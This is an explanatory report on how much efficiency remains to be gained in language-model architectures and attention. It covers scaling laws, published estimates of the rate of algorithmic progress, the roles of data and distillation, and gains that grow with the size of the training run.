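# How much efficiency is left to gain in neural architectures and attention

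## Attention, training cost and what counts as headroom

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Its architecture determines which calculations it does, in what order, and how information from earlier in the text reaches the next prediction. Almost all current models descend from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Researchers have kept improving it since. A better architecture predicts equally well with less arithmetic, less training text, or both. How much more can be saved affects what AI will cost and how far it can advance without more hardware. Estimates of the savings so far differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), partly because people count different things.

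### How a transformer works

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer, thousands in large models today), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. Both add their output to the vectors they receive instead of overwriting them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

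Attention starts by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including it. The result is a score for each of them, high when query and key point the same way. The layer divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, because large scores stall learning, and a function called softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form:

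Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a layer could update its representation of "it" by giving "trophy" most of the weight. Layers run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, so that one head can track grammar while another tracks reference. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

Attention takes a lot of computation because it matches every query with every key. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs and a text of 2,000 tokens has about two million, so doubling the length quadruples this work. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) counts the operations for n tokens and vectors of length d. Making the queries, keys and values takes on the order of nd² operations, and scoring the pairs and summing the values takes on the order of n²d. Ignoring constants, the pairwise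 part therefore takes n/d times as many operations as making the queries, keys and values. With vectors of length 4,000, that is a quarter as many at 1,000 tokens and 25 times as many at 100,000 tokens.

The older alternative, a recurrent layer, processes the text token by token and carries forward a summary of what came before, which takes on the order of nd² operations. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention takes fewer operations when the text has fewer tokens than the vector has dimensions, as was usually true of the sentences they translated. Context lengths, the number of tokens a model processes at once, are now often far greater than the vector's dimension, but the n² term alone doesn't determine attention's share of a model's total compute.

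### Training compute and the scaling law

Training consists of showing the model a great deal of text, having it predict each next token, and adjusting its parameters (the learned weights) after each batch of predictions. The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. A common approximation, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, is

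C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total number of FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and four when it works out the corrections. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Comparing pairs of tokens involves no parameters, so the formula leaves out attention's quadratic cost. That matters little for short training texts and a lot for long ones.

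The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token of a test text, it takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then averages the results. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the right token.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who built Chinchilla, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula to the losses:

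L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens as before. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because a writer's next word is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

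The original constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart, refitted the formula, and traced the discrepancy largely to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, these give 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or a loss of about 1.97, which is about 0.16 above the floor, E. The original fit put the floor at 1.69 and would leave about 0.23, so the remaining headroom depends a good deal on E, which nobody can measure directly.

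A better architecture can shrink A and B or raise a and b, but it cannot lower E if E is the unpredictability of the text. If E is only the level at which a curve fitted to transformers flattens, a better architecture might lower it.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Losses this close together are hard to interpret, so researchers usually convert an improvement into the compute it saves. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call this the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers train one model on compute C without the new method and another on the same C with it. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the second model's better performance. The gain is C′/C.

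Efficiency gains are often easier to measure at fixed performance. Suppose the old method needs 10²² FLOPs to reach some loss, and a new method needs 40% less, or 6 × 10²¹. The gain is 1/0.6, or 1.67x. A 50% saving is a 2x gain and a 90% saving is a 10x gain, so percentages understate the differences between large improvements. On the refitted scaling law, a 1.67x gain at Chinchilla's scale would lower the loss from about 1.974 to about 1.960. Achieving that small reduction with the old method would take a training run with two-thirds more compute.

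Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. A run of 10²⁴ FLOPs with the new method has an effective compute of 1.67 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, because the old method would have needed that much to perform as well.

A single number can describe an efficiency gain only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Its experiments compared transformers with the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. The transformer's advantage was 7.9x at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach, so neither figure alone describes the gain from transformers.

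### Four savings that people run together

Training with fewer FLOPs, training on fewer tokens, generating more efficiently and handling long contexts more efficiently are different savings, and a method can deliver one without the others.

Under C ≈ 6ND, a model with twice the parameters and half the training tokens takes the same number of FLOPs to train. Larger models also need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so a developer can use more FLOPs to make up for having less text. Reducing the FLOPs per token lowers training compute, but the model still needs just as much text. Data efficiency, meaning performance from a fixed number of training tokens, matters most to a developer who is running out of good text, and a compute-equivalent gain alone does not measure it.

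A model also uses compute for every token it generates. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, whereas the scaling law favours roughly 20 for a fixed training budget. By the 6ND formula, its training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than Chinchilla's, though it has roughly a ninth of the parameters and the scaling law would predict a worse loss for it on the same text. This wastes training compute, but it makes sense because a small model takes less compute to run, and van Duijn and colleagues describe the over-training as deliberate.

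Long contexts take more memory during generation, which a count of training FLOPs does not include. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this key-value cache grows with the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how much a single layer stores. At about 32,000 tokens, an attention layer with a cache design that already saves memory stores 128 MiB, and a layer restricted to the latest 4,096 tokens stores 16 MiB. The paper's recurrent layer stores about 1 MiB, however long the text.

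Ordinary test scores also do not always show what a model loses when full attention is replaced. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared models with different proportions of linear recurrent layers, which summarise the past in a fixed-size state, and full attention, which compares every token with every earlier one. General language scores stayed between about 0.55 and 0.57 for most designs, whatever the mix. On RULER, a test of finding things in long texts, models with no full attention scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, compared with about 0.42 for full attention in every layer.

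### Headroom

Headroom is the efficiency gain still available. If a stated baseline needs compute C to reach a given loss, and C* is the least compute any permitted method would need to reach the same loss, then the headroom in compute is C/C*. Headroom in data efficiency is the same ratio measured in training tokens.

A figure for headroom therefore needs a baseline, a scale (the size of the training run) and a rule about which changes count. Three rules are in common use, each wider than the one before:

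- Refinement within the transformer family. Layers still look things up among earlier tokens by attention, but their parts may change: normalisation, the encoding of token positions, the feed-forward network, which earlier tokens attention covers.
- A new architecture. The way information travels between tokens may change too.
- All software. This adds the training algorithm, the split of the budget between parameters and tokens, the training data, and whatever happens to the model after its main training.

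Estimates of headroom can only grow as more kinds of improvement are counted, and they may grow a great deal. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that switching from an earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and training data to Chinchilla's cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the largest scales, without any change to layer design. An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, suggests that most measured software progress may be due to better data. If so, a forecast that applies the historical rate for all software to attention and layer design will be far too high.

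C* is also unobservable. Building a better method proves that the headroom was at least as large as that method's gain, but showing that the headroom was no larger requires a proof or an argument about limits, which is much harder to find.

### A hard case: three recurrent layers to every attention layer

Hybrid models blur the line between refining the transformer and replacing it, because they use linear recurrent layers for most of their depth and attention for the rest. Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The institute kept it close to Olmo 3, its earlier transformer. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion and trains slightly faster. It reached the same loss as Olmo 3 on web text with 35% fewer tokens and FLOPs, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. The gain is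 about 1.5x or 2x depending on the measure, and both figures come from one pair of models.

There is a decent case for calling this a refinement. The recurrent layer takes the same queries, keys and values as attention, and Merrill and colleagues write that it "fits seamlessly" into the existing design. The rest of each layer is unchanged. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) defines such models as "hybrid Transformers", in which some number of linear layers follows each full-attention layer. When that number is zero, the model is an ordinary transformer. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) likewise treats the share of full-attention layers as adjustable, so there is no natural point at which one architecture becomes another.

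On the other hand, recurrence is what the transformer removed in 2017. Three quarters of Olmo Hybrid's layers cannot look back at earlier tokens and have only a running summary of fixed size. The Olmo Hybrid paper itself refers to "switching to a fundamentally different architecture", and it proves that a mix of recurrent and attention layers can represent some problems that neither kind can represent alone.

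The most usable test for a new architecture is probably how a model's layers access earlier tokens. If they read stored vectors of those tokens, even only a selection, the model is a refined transformer. If some layers read a fixed-size summary instead, as in Olmo Hybrid, the architecture is new. The label matters less than it seems to, though, because developers have already switched to hybrids in large models. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 studied has full attention in only 15 of its 60 token-mixing layers. The gain from going hybrid counts as headroom under the new-architecture rule if the baseline is Olmo 3, but Qwen3.5 probably already has most of that gain.

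## Estimates of how fast efficiency has improved

The most common way to guess how much efficiency is left to gain is to measure how fast it has improved and extend the trend. A rate of 3x a year means that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls to a third every year, or halves about every seven and a half months. The error bars on the published estimates that Epoch AI collected in February 2026 run from 1.1x to 300x a year for pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Most of these estimates come from studying existing models, which can be done in two ways.

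### Lines through the cheapest models

The simpler method starts with a level of performance, say GPT-2's loss on a set of Wikipedia articles. The researcher lists later models that did about as well, keeps those with a figure for training compute, and plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date. A straight line through the models that used the least compute slopes downward, and its slope gives the rate of efficiency improvement.

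Ho and colleagues used one dataset to estimate how quickly the compute needed for three levels of performance fell. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from Nvidia, halved every 14.9 months. The halving time was 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher. These rates correspond to efficiency gains of 1.75x, 4.1x and 3.3x per year.

Few models perform at any given level, so one or two outliers can determine the estimated rate of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, a line through those two models implies an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, per year.

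### A formula with the date in it

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues fitted one formula to all their models at once. They gathered more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and could use 231 of them, released between 2012 and 2023. For each they had a release date, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the loss on one of three standard test texts. They then put the date into the Chinchilla scaling law:

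L = A/(N·e^(gt))^a + B/(D·e^(ht))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are yearly growth rates, fitted along with the other constants. The formula treats a model from a later year as if it had more parameters and more text than it really had. It leaves out the irreducible loss, E, which could not be estimated well from these models. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. The central estimates are about 0.06 for g and 0.9 for h, which give a halving time of roughly 0.72 years.

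Ho and colleagues reported a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a little under 3x a year, and most later work still starts from this figure. They also tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The version they presented at NeurIPS gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year.

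Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000x, but nobody has observed one that large. No comparison in the dataset shows even 10,000x, partly because nobody in 2014 trained models with the budgets of 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to this growth and to larger datasets.

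The estimates of g and h are much less certain than the estimate of their sum. When the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data, fits with a higher g had a lower h. So the study estimates how fast compute efficiency improved but cannot show whether models came to need fewer parameters or less text. A developer who is short of text would most want to know whether models need less of it.

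### Whether good methods go with big budgets

The formula gives every lab the same efficiency in a given year, though labs clearly differ. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this matters because a lab decides how much text to train on after seeing how well its methods work in smaller runs, so the quality of its methods is probably related to the size of its budget. The fit includes budgets but not quality, so it attributes some of the effect of quality to budget.

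If the labs with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to the text rather than to the passage of time, and so underestimates the rate of improvement. But labs with good methods might train on less text, because they can beat their rivals without paying for a larger run, and the fit would then overestimate the rate. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

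Whitfill does not know which case holds, but one piece of evidence points to the second. Ho and colleagues put the exponent b at 0.04, while experiments that vary only the scale put it at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues calculate h by dividing a yearly effect of 0.036 by b, so the higher exponent would lower h from 0.9 to about 0.1. The text needed for a given loss would then shrink by 1.1x a year instead of 2.5x, and each halving would take about nine times as long.

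Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the range of their data explains the difference. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOPs, where a steep curve and a shallow one are hard to tell apart. They also checked whether leaving out the irreducible loss had caused the low exponent, but including it changed little. A factor of nine looks more like a worst case for the error than a correction to apply. But Anson Ho, the study's first author, later called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", and nobody has since shown the direction of the bias.

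### Newer estimates, from 4x to 60x

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guesses in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the rate is "maybe ~4x/year", up from 1.68x in a paper his team published in 2020. This is the best-known figure from inside a lab, but he gives no data for it. He describes a steady supply of improvements, many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and an occasional 10x. If these multiply together, two 2x improvements or about eight 1.2x improvements a year would give 4x. His figure also includes better use of the hardware, which other estimates count under hardware or leave out.

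The highest serious estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The paper applies the line method to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks, and draws a separate line for each of a dozen score levels. The median slope is 16x a year, and an average weighted by how much the author trusted each line is about 60x. The author's overall guess for the coming year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

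A critic replied that the result rested on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for weak methods with enormous amounts of compute. Starting from an inefficient model makes later progress look faster than it was. When the author reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. The wider complaint that the method is unreliable is harder to answer, because the individual lines range from 2x to 30,000x a year. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, a difference that a week of research can't explain.

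MIRI's figure is probably too high as a measure of efficiency at the frontier, for two reasons. First, a company catching up knows that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). This reduces the compute it needs but doesn't let the leader go further on the same compute. Second, newer models tend to reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use, where a count of training FLOPs misses it. MIRI's post distinguishes efficiency in catching up from efficiency at the frontier.

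In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimated that efficiency improves 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This covers all of training, including the stages after pre-training, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier 3x. Part of the evidence is gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam after about the same training compute. That comparison gives 2x to 5x a year. Ho also notes that 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their algorithms don't look that different. His explanation is that data improved and that some gains grow with the size of the training run.

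Work from the second half of 2026 has not narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no later estimate of the rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mention that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, about 2.5x a year, and they list the real rate inside the labs among the biggest unknowns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses rates from earlier studies to simulate whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own progress without more hardware. Existing estimates differ more on the rate of efficiency progress than on any other input to the simulations, by an order of magnitude. When the simulations are ranked by that rate, a self-sustaining acceleration never happens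 in the slowest fifth and happens in 85% of the fastest fifth.

### How much of the rate is architecture

All these rates mix architecture with everything else that changed. Ho and colleagues isolated one architectural change by adding a term to their formula for whether a model is a transformer. They estimate that the switch to transformers was equivalent to 7.2x more compute, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. Counted in doublings, that is about a fifth of the 22,000x, or nearly two years of average progress. Better ways of computing attention may also have contributed indirectly, because they helped make longer contexts practical and models do better with more context. By a rough calculation in the same paper, longer contexts lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as all algorithmic progress did. The main estimate does not control for context length.

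Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the remainder comes from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has an architecture and training set-up "practically identical" to those of Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge quantities of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Architectural changes over the same years, such as normalising queries and keys or dividing the feed-forward network into more specialised parts, look minor by comparison. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of which came from the big AI labs as far as Millidge can tell.

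Millidge admits to presenting no detailed evidence, and the Qwen example is weaker than it sounds because Qwen3's dataset was also larger. A better objection comes from how Ho and colleagues measured progress. They used the loss on a fixed set of ordinary texts, mostly Wikipedia articles, where training on exam questions should help little. Other improvements in the data could still have helped, and they say their method cannot separate these from better use of the same data. Epoch AI adds that some of the studies that found very fast rates tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

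Millidge proposed a direct test, training old and new architectures on old and new data with compute fixed. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a version of it in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year, from GPT-2 and its Reddit-linked web pages in 2019 to OLMo 2 and the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb in 2025. They trained combinations of these from scratch, chose the best model size for each compute budget, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer data was equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and the newer recipe to 3.7 times as much. The recipe includes the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the initial parameter values and the learning-rate schedule as well as the layers, so architecture and attention account for only part of the 3.7x.

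Improving the recipe and data together gave a gain of 1.57x a year. Over six years that is about 15x, far less than the 44x from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x. The two effects on benchmark scores mostly added up independently, but they seem to overlap a good deal when converted into compute.

This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's side, but the largest runs used about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. Patel and Han think the data advantage might shrink in bigger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need a lot of it. They also argue that much of the work on models went into keeping large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that small runs don't have. Every test used a context of 2,048 tokens, too short for most savings on attention to show. So 3.7x probably understates the gain from better models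 at the frontier, though the experiment can't show by how much.

### Falling prices and distillation

The price of using a model has also fallen fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark from the number of tokens it used and the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted that cost as a function of the model's score and the date. Among the cheapest models at each level of quality, the price of a given score on hard science and mathematics questions fell 5x to 10x a year from 2024 to 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they looked separately at open-weight models, which have little room for a markup because anyone can host them. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found a remaining decline of about 3x a year.

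That is close to the 3x for pre-training, but the two studies measure different things, so the agreement means little. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes that distillation explains most of the drop in prices. Each time the largest models improve, developers use them to train better small models, which then reach scores that used to require a large one. Distillation can save this much. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

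The pattern of prices is consistent with distillation. Prices fell 31x a year for the highest-scoring group of models, where a new and better teacher would make the most difference, and 1.7x a year for the lowest-scoring group. But Gundlach and colleagues mention a second possible cause, mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network. That saving is architectural, and nobody has measured how much of the fall comes from each cause. To the extent that distillation is responsible, falling prices are poor evidence about architecture, because the same layers are being trained with a better teacher.

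### Why a rate gives no ceiling

Even if everyone agreed on how fast efficiency has improved, that rate would not determine how much headroom is left, because the rate depends on the methods people have found and the headroom depends on the best method that could exist. For example, if the compute needed for a given loss had fallen 3x a year for a decade, the remaining headroom could still be 10x, which would last about two years at that rate, or 10,000x, which would last more than eight.

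The statistical method could not reveal a limit, because its formula assumes that efficiency grows by a constant percentage every year, so extending it gives unlimited gains. Actual progress has been less steady. Replacing recurrent networks with the transformer was one step, and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and text was another. Labs can make each such change only once, so they can keep up the average only by finding others of similar size. Gains from filtering text are also limited, since most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl.

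Researchers could also find improvements faster than before, because there are more of them and AI systems now do part of the work. Ho and colleagues decline to forecast for this reason. They checked whether progress had already slowed by comparing the rate before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. The rate was higher afterwards every time, but the difference was usually too small to distinguish from noise in their data.

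## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The rates in the last section compare models from different years, and developers trained the later ones with far more compute. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula in which a new method improves efficiency by the same factor whatever the size of the training run. If some methods help more in larger runs, part of the measured progress came from growing compute budgets that made existing methods more effective. A developer whose compute budget stays fixed would then gain much less than the historical trend implies.

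### Why a steeper curve gives a growing gain

A compute-equivalent gain is scale-invariant if it is the same multiple at every size of training run, and scale-dependent if it changes with size. The slope of a method's scaling law determines which kind of gain it has.

Take the part of the loss above the irreducible floor, and suppose that it falls as a power of training compute: a·C^(−p) for the old method and b·C^(−q) for the new one. If the old method spends C, the new method reaches the same loss with an amount C′, where

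b·C′^(−q) = a·C^(−p)

Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/q) · C^(p/q), so the gain is

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

When the slopes are equal, the exponent 1 − p/q is zero and the gain is constant. With p = q = 0.1, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every scale reduces the compute needed by a factor of (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9. When q is greater than p, the gain keeps growing as long as both curves hold. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.08, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. When q is smaller than p, the gain shrinks, and past some size the new method is worse than the old one.

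This formula gives the gain as a function of the old method's compute. As a function of the new method's compute, the gain is (a/b)^(1/p) · C′^(q/p − 1), and the exponent in the example is 0.25 instead of 0.2. Over eight orders of magnitude of compute, the gain then grows 100-fold instead of 40-fold, so extrapolating a gain requires knowing which method's compute was used.

### Small experiments with old and new components

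Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the 22,000x estimate from known inventions. They began with ablations, replacing one component at a time in a modern transformer trained on public web text and measuring how much more compute each older component needed to reach the same loss. Few components made much difference. Moving normalisation (a rescaling step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range) from after each sublayer to before it gave a 1.87x gain. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each parameter, gave 1.67x. A simpler kind of normalisation gave 9%, and three common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

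Multiplying the gains measured one at a time predicts a total of 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x. Several of the changes probably fix the same problem. Better normalisation and better optimisers both steady training, for example, so either one adds less when the other is already in place. The 7.9x comes from fitted curves, and comparing individual training runs gives 5.9x. Drawing on other studies, the researchers estimated that innovations they had not tested add less than another 10x, which puts the total for small runs under 100x.

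They then trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and single-layer LSTMs of 1.6 million to 11 million, tuned the learning rate with equal effort for each family, and fitted a power law to the best runs. The transformer's curve was steeper, which explains why its advantage over the LSTM grows from 7.9x to 29x as the loss target gets harder. They also trained a "retro" transformer with four later refinements undone: the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of token positions and the learning-rate schedule. Its curve had almost the same slope as the modern one, and swapping the optimiser made little difference to the slope either. So the gain from switching from recurrence to attention seems to depend on scale, unlike the gains from the refinements.

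These were very weak models. The first version of the paper used loss targets of 5.3 and 4.4, which mean the model typically gave the right token a probability of 0.5% and 1.2%, against about 14% for Chinchilla. Each training sequence had 128 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little literature on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning to scale transformers. They accept that a better LSTM recipe could narrow the gap or change its slope.

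### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change in their account is the Chinchilla correction, which involves no new layers at all. The rule it replaced came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Kaplan's fits had gone wrong for several reasons, among them that the models were small and that the parameter count left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Gundlach and colleagues write Kaplan's rule as

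N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

so most of any increase in the budget goes into a larger model. Under the original Chinchilla fit, the exponents are about 0.45 and 0.55. To find the gain, they put Kaplan's N and D into the Chinchilla loss formula and calculate how much compute the Chinchilla split would need for the same loss. The table works this out for four budgets. The last column repeats the calculation with the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.

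| Training compute | Kaplan split | Chinchilla split (original constants) | Gain, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 50 million parameters, 3.3 billion tokens | 81 million parameters, 2.1 billion tokens | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.65 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 10²² FLOPs | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4x | 2.2x |
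| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18x | 7.8x |

The two rules nearly agree at the scales that Kaplan's team could test, so small experiments could not have revealed this gain. The mistake wastes a lot of compute only at far larger scales. Developers who already split the budget sensibly have nothing more to gain from correcting it, however large their runs become.

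### The total, and how far it reaches beyond the data

Combining these gains and extending the curves to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. Measured in doublings, 88% of it comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which together give about 1,270x. Everything else gives about 2.6x. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x, and the researchers suggest that better data, better tokenisers or many small improvements might account for the difference.

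Earlier versions gave different totals. The first, from November 2025, gave 6,930x for the same period and 21,400x at 2025 budgets. In the current version, from November 2026, the measured gaps between LSTM and transformer in the small runs are slightly larger than the first version's 6.3x and 26x, but the total is less than half as big. This is what one would expect if nearly all of the total comes from extrapolating the curves.

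The first version's numbers show how this happens. The gain was 6.3x for a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and Epoch AI puts the 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. So the gain grew 4.1-fold while compute grew 30-fold, and the exponent is

ln 4.1 / ln 30 ≈ 0.42

The compute here is the transformer's, so this is q/p − 1 in the notation above. Going from 10¹⁵ to 10²³ FLOPs multiplies compute by 10⁸, and the gain becomes

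6.3 × 10^(8 × 0.42) ≈ 14,000x

If the exponent is 0.37, the same calculation gives about 5,700x. Each change of 0.01 in the exponent changes the result by about 20%, and 0.37 is well within the reasonable range. The current version's gaps of 7.9x and 29x would give 0.38 over the same 30-fold range of compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), a discussion of the paper by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the gains at about 6x for 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 28x for 10¹⁷. Those figures give an exponent of 0.33 and only about 2,800x at 10²³.

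The underlying slopes are small, which makes this worse. The first version has q = 0.094 for the transformer, so an exponent of 0.42 requires p = 0.066 for the LSTM and an exponent of 0.37 requires p = 0.069. A difference of 0.003 in one fitted slope therefore changes the estimate from 14,000x to 5,700x. The first version also fitted only points from 10¹⁶ FLOPs upwards, and according to Epoch AI the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷, so the LSTM's slope is fitted over less than a factor of ten in compute and extrapolated over roughly six more orders of magnitude. A direct check is unlikely, because an LSTM would need about 10²⁷ FLOPs to match a 10²³-FLOP transformer if the 14,000x is right.

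*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check at an intermediate scale. It estimated the transformer's gain from the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues published for their translation models. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the best rival 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of 23x. The larger transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and a rival of similar quality 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of 52x. The gain is bigger in the larger comparison, as expected if gains grow with scale, though the rival there was an ensemble of several models and so used an unusual amount of compute. The first version of the Gundlach paper extrapolated to about 91x at the budgets of 2017. That is nearly double the higher figure, so the extrapolation may already be too high at that point, but translation is a different enough task that this isn't conclusive.

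Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments on two small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expected some methods to help at any scale and others to help only with a lot of compute. Sharing one set of keys and values among all attention heads, which saves memory during generation, had a gain of 0.67x in the smaller model and 0.93x in the larger one. Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, went from 0.52x to 0.96x. Both gains rose with model size but stayed below 1x, meaning neither method beat the baseline.

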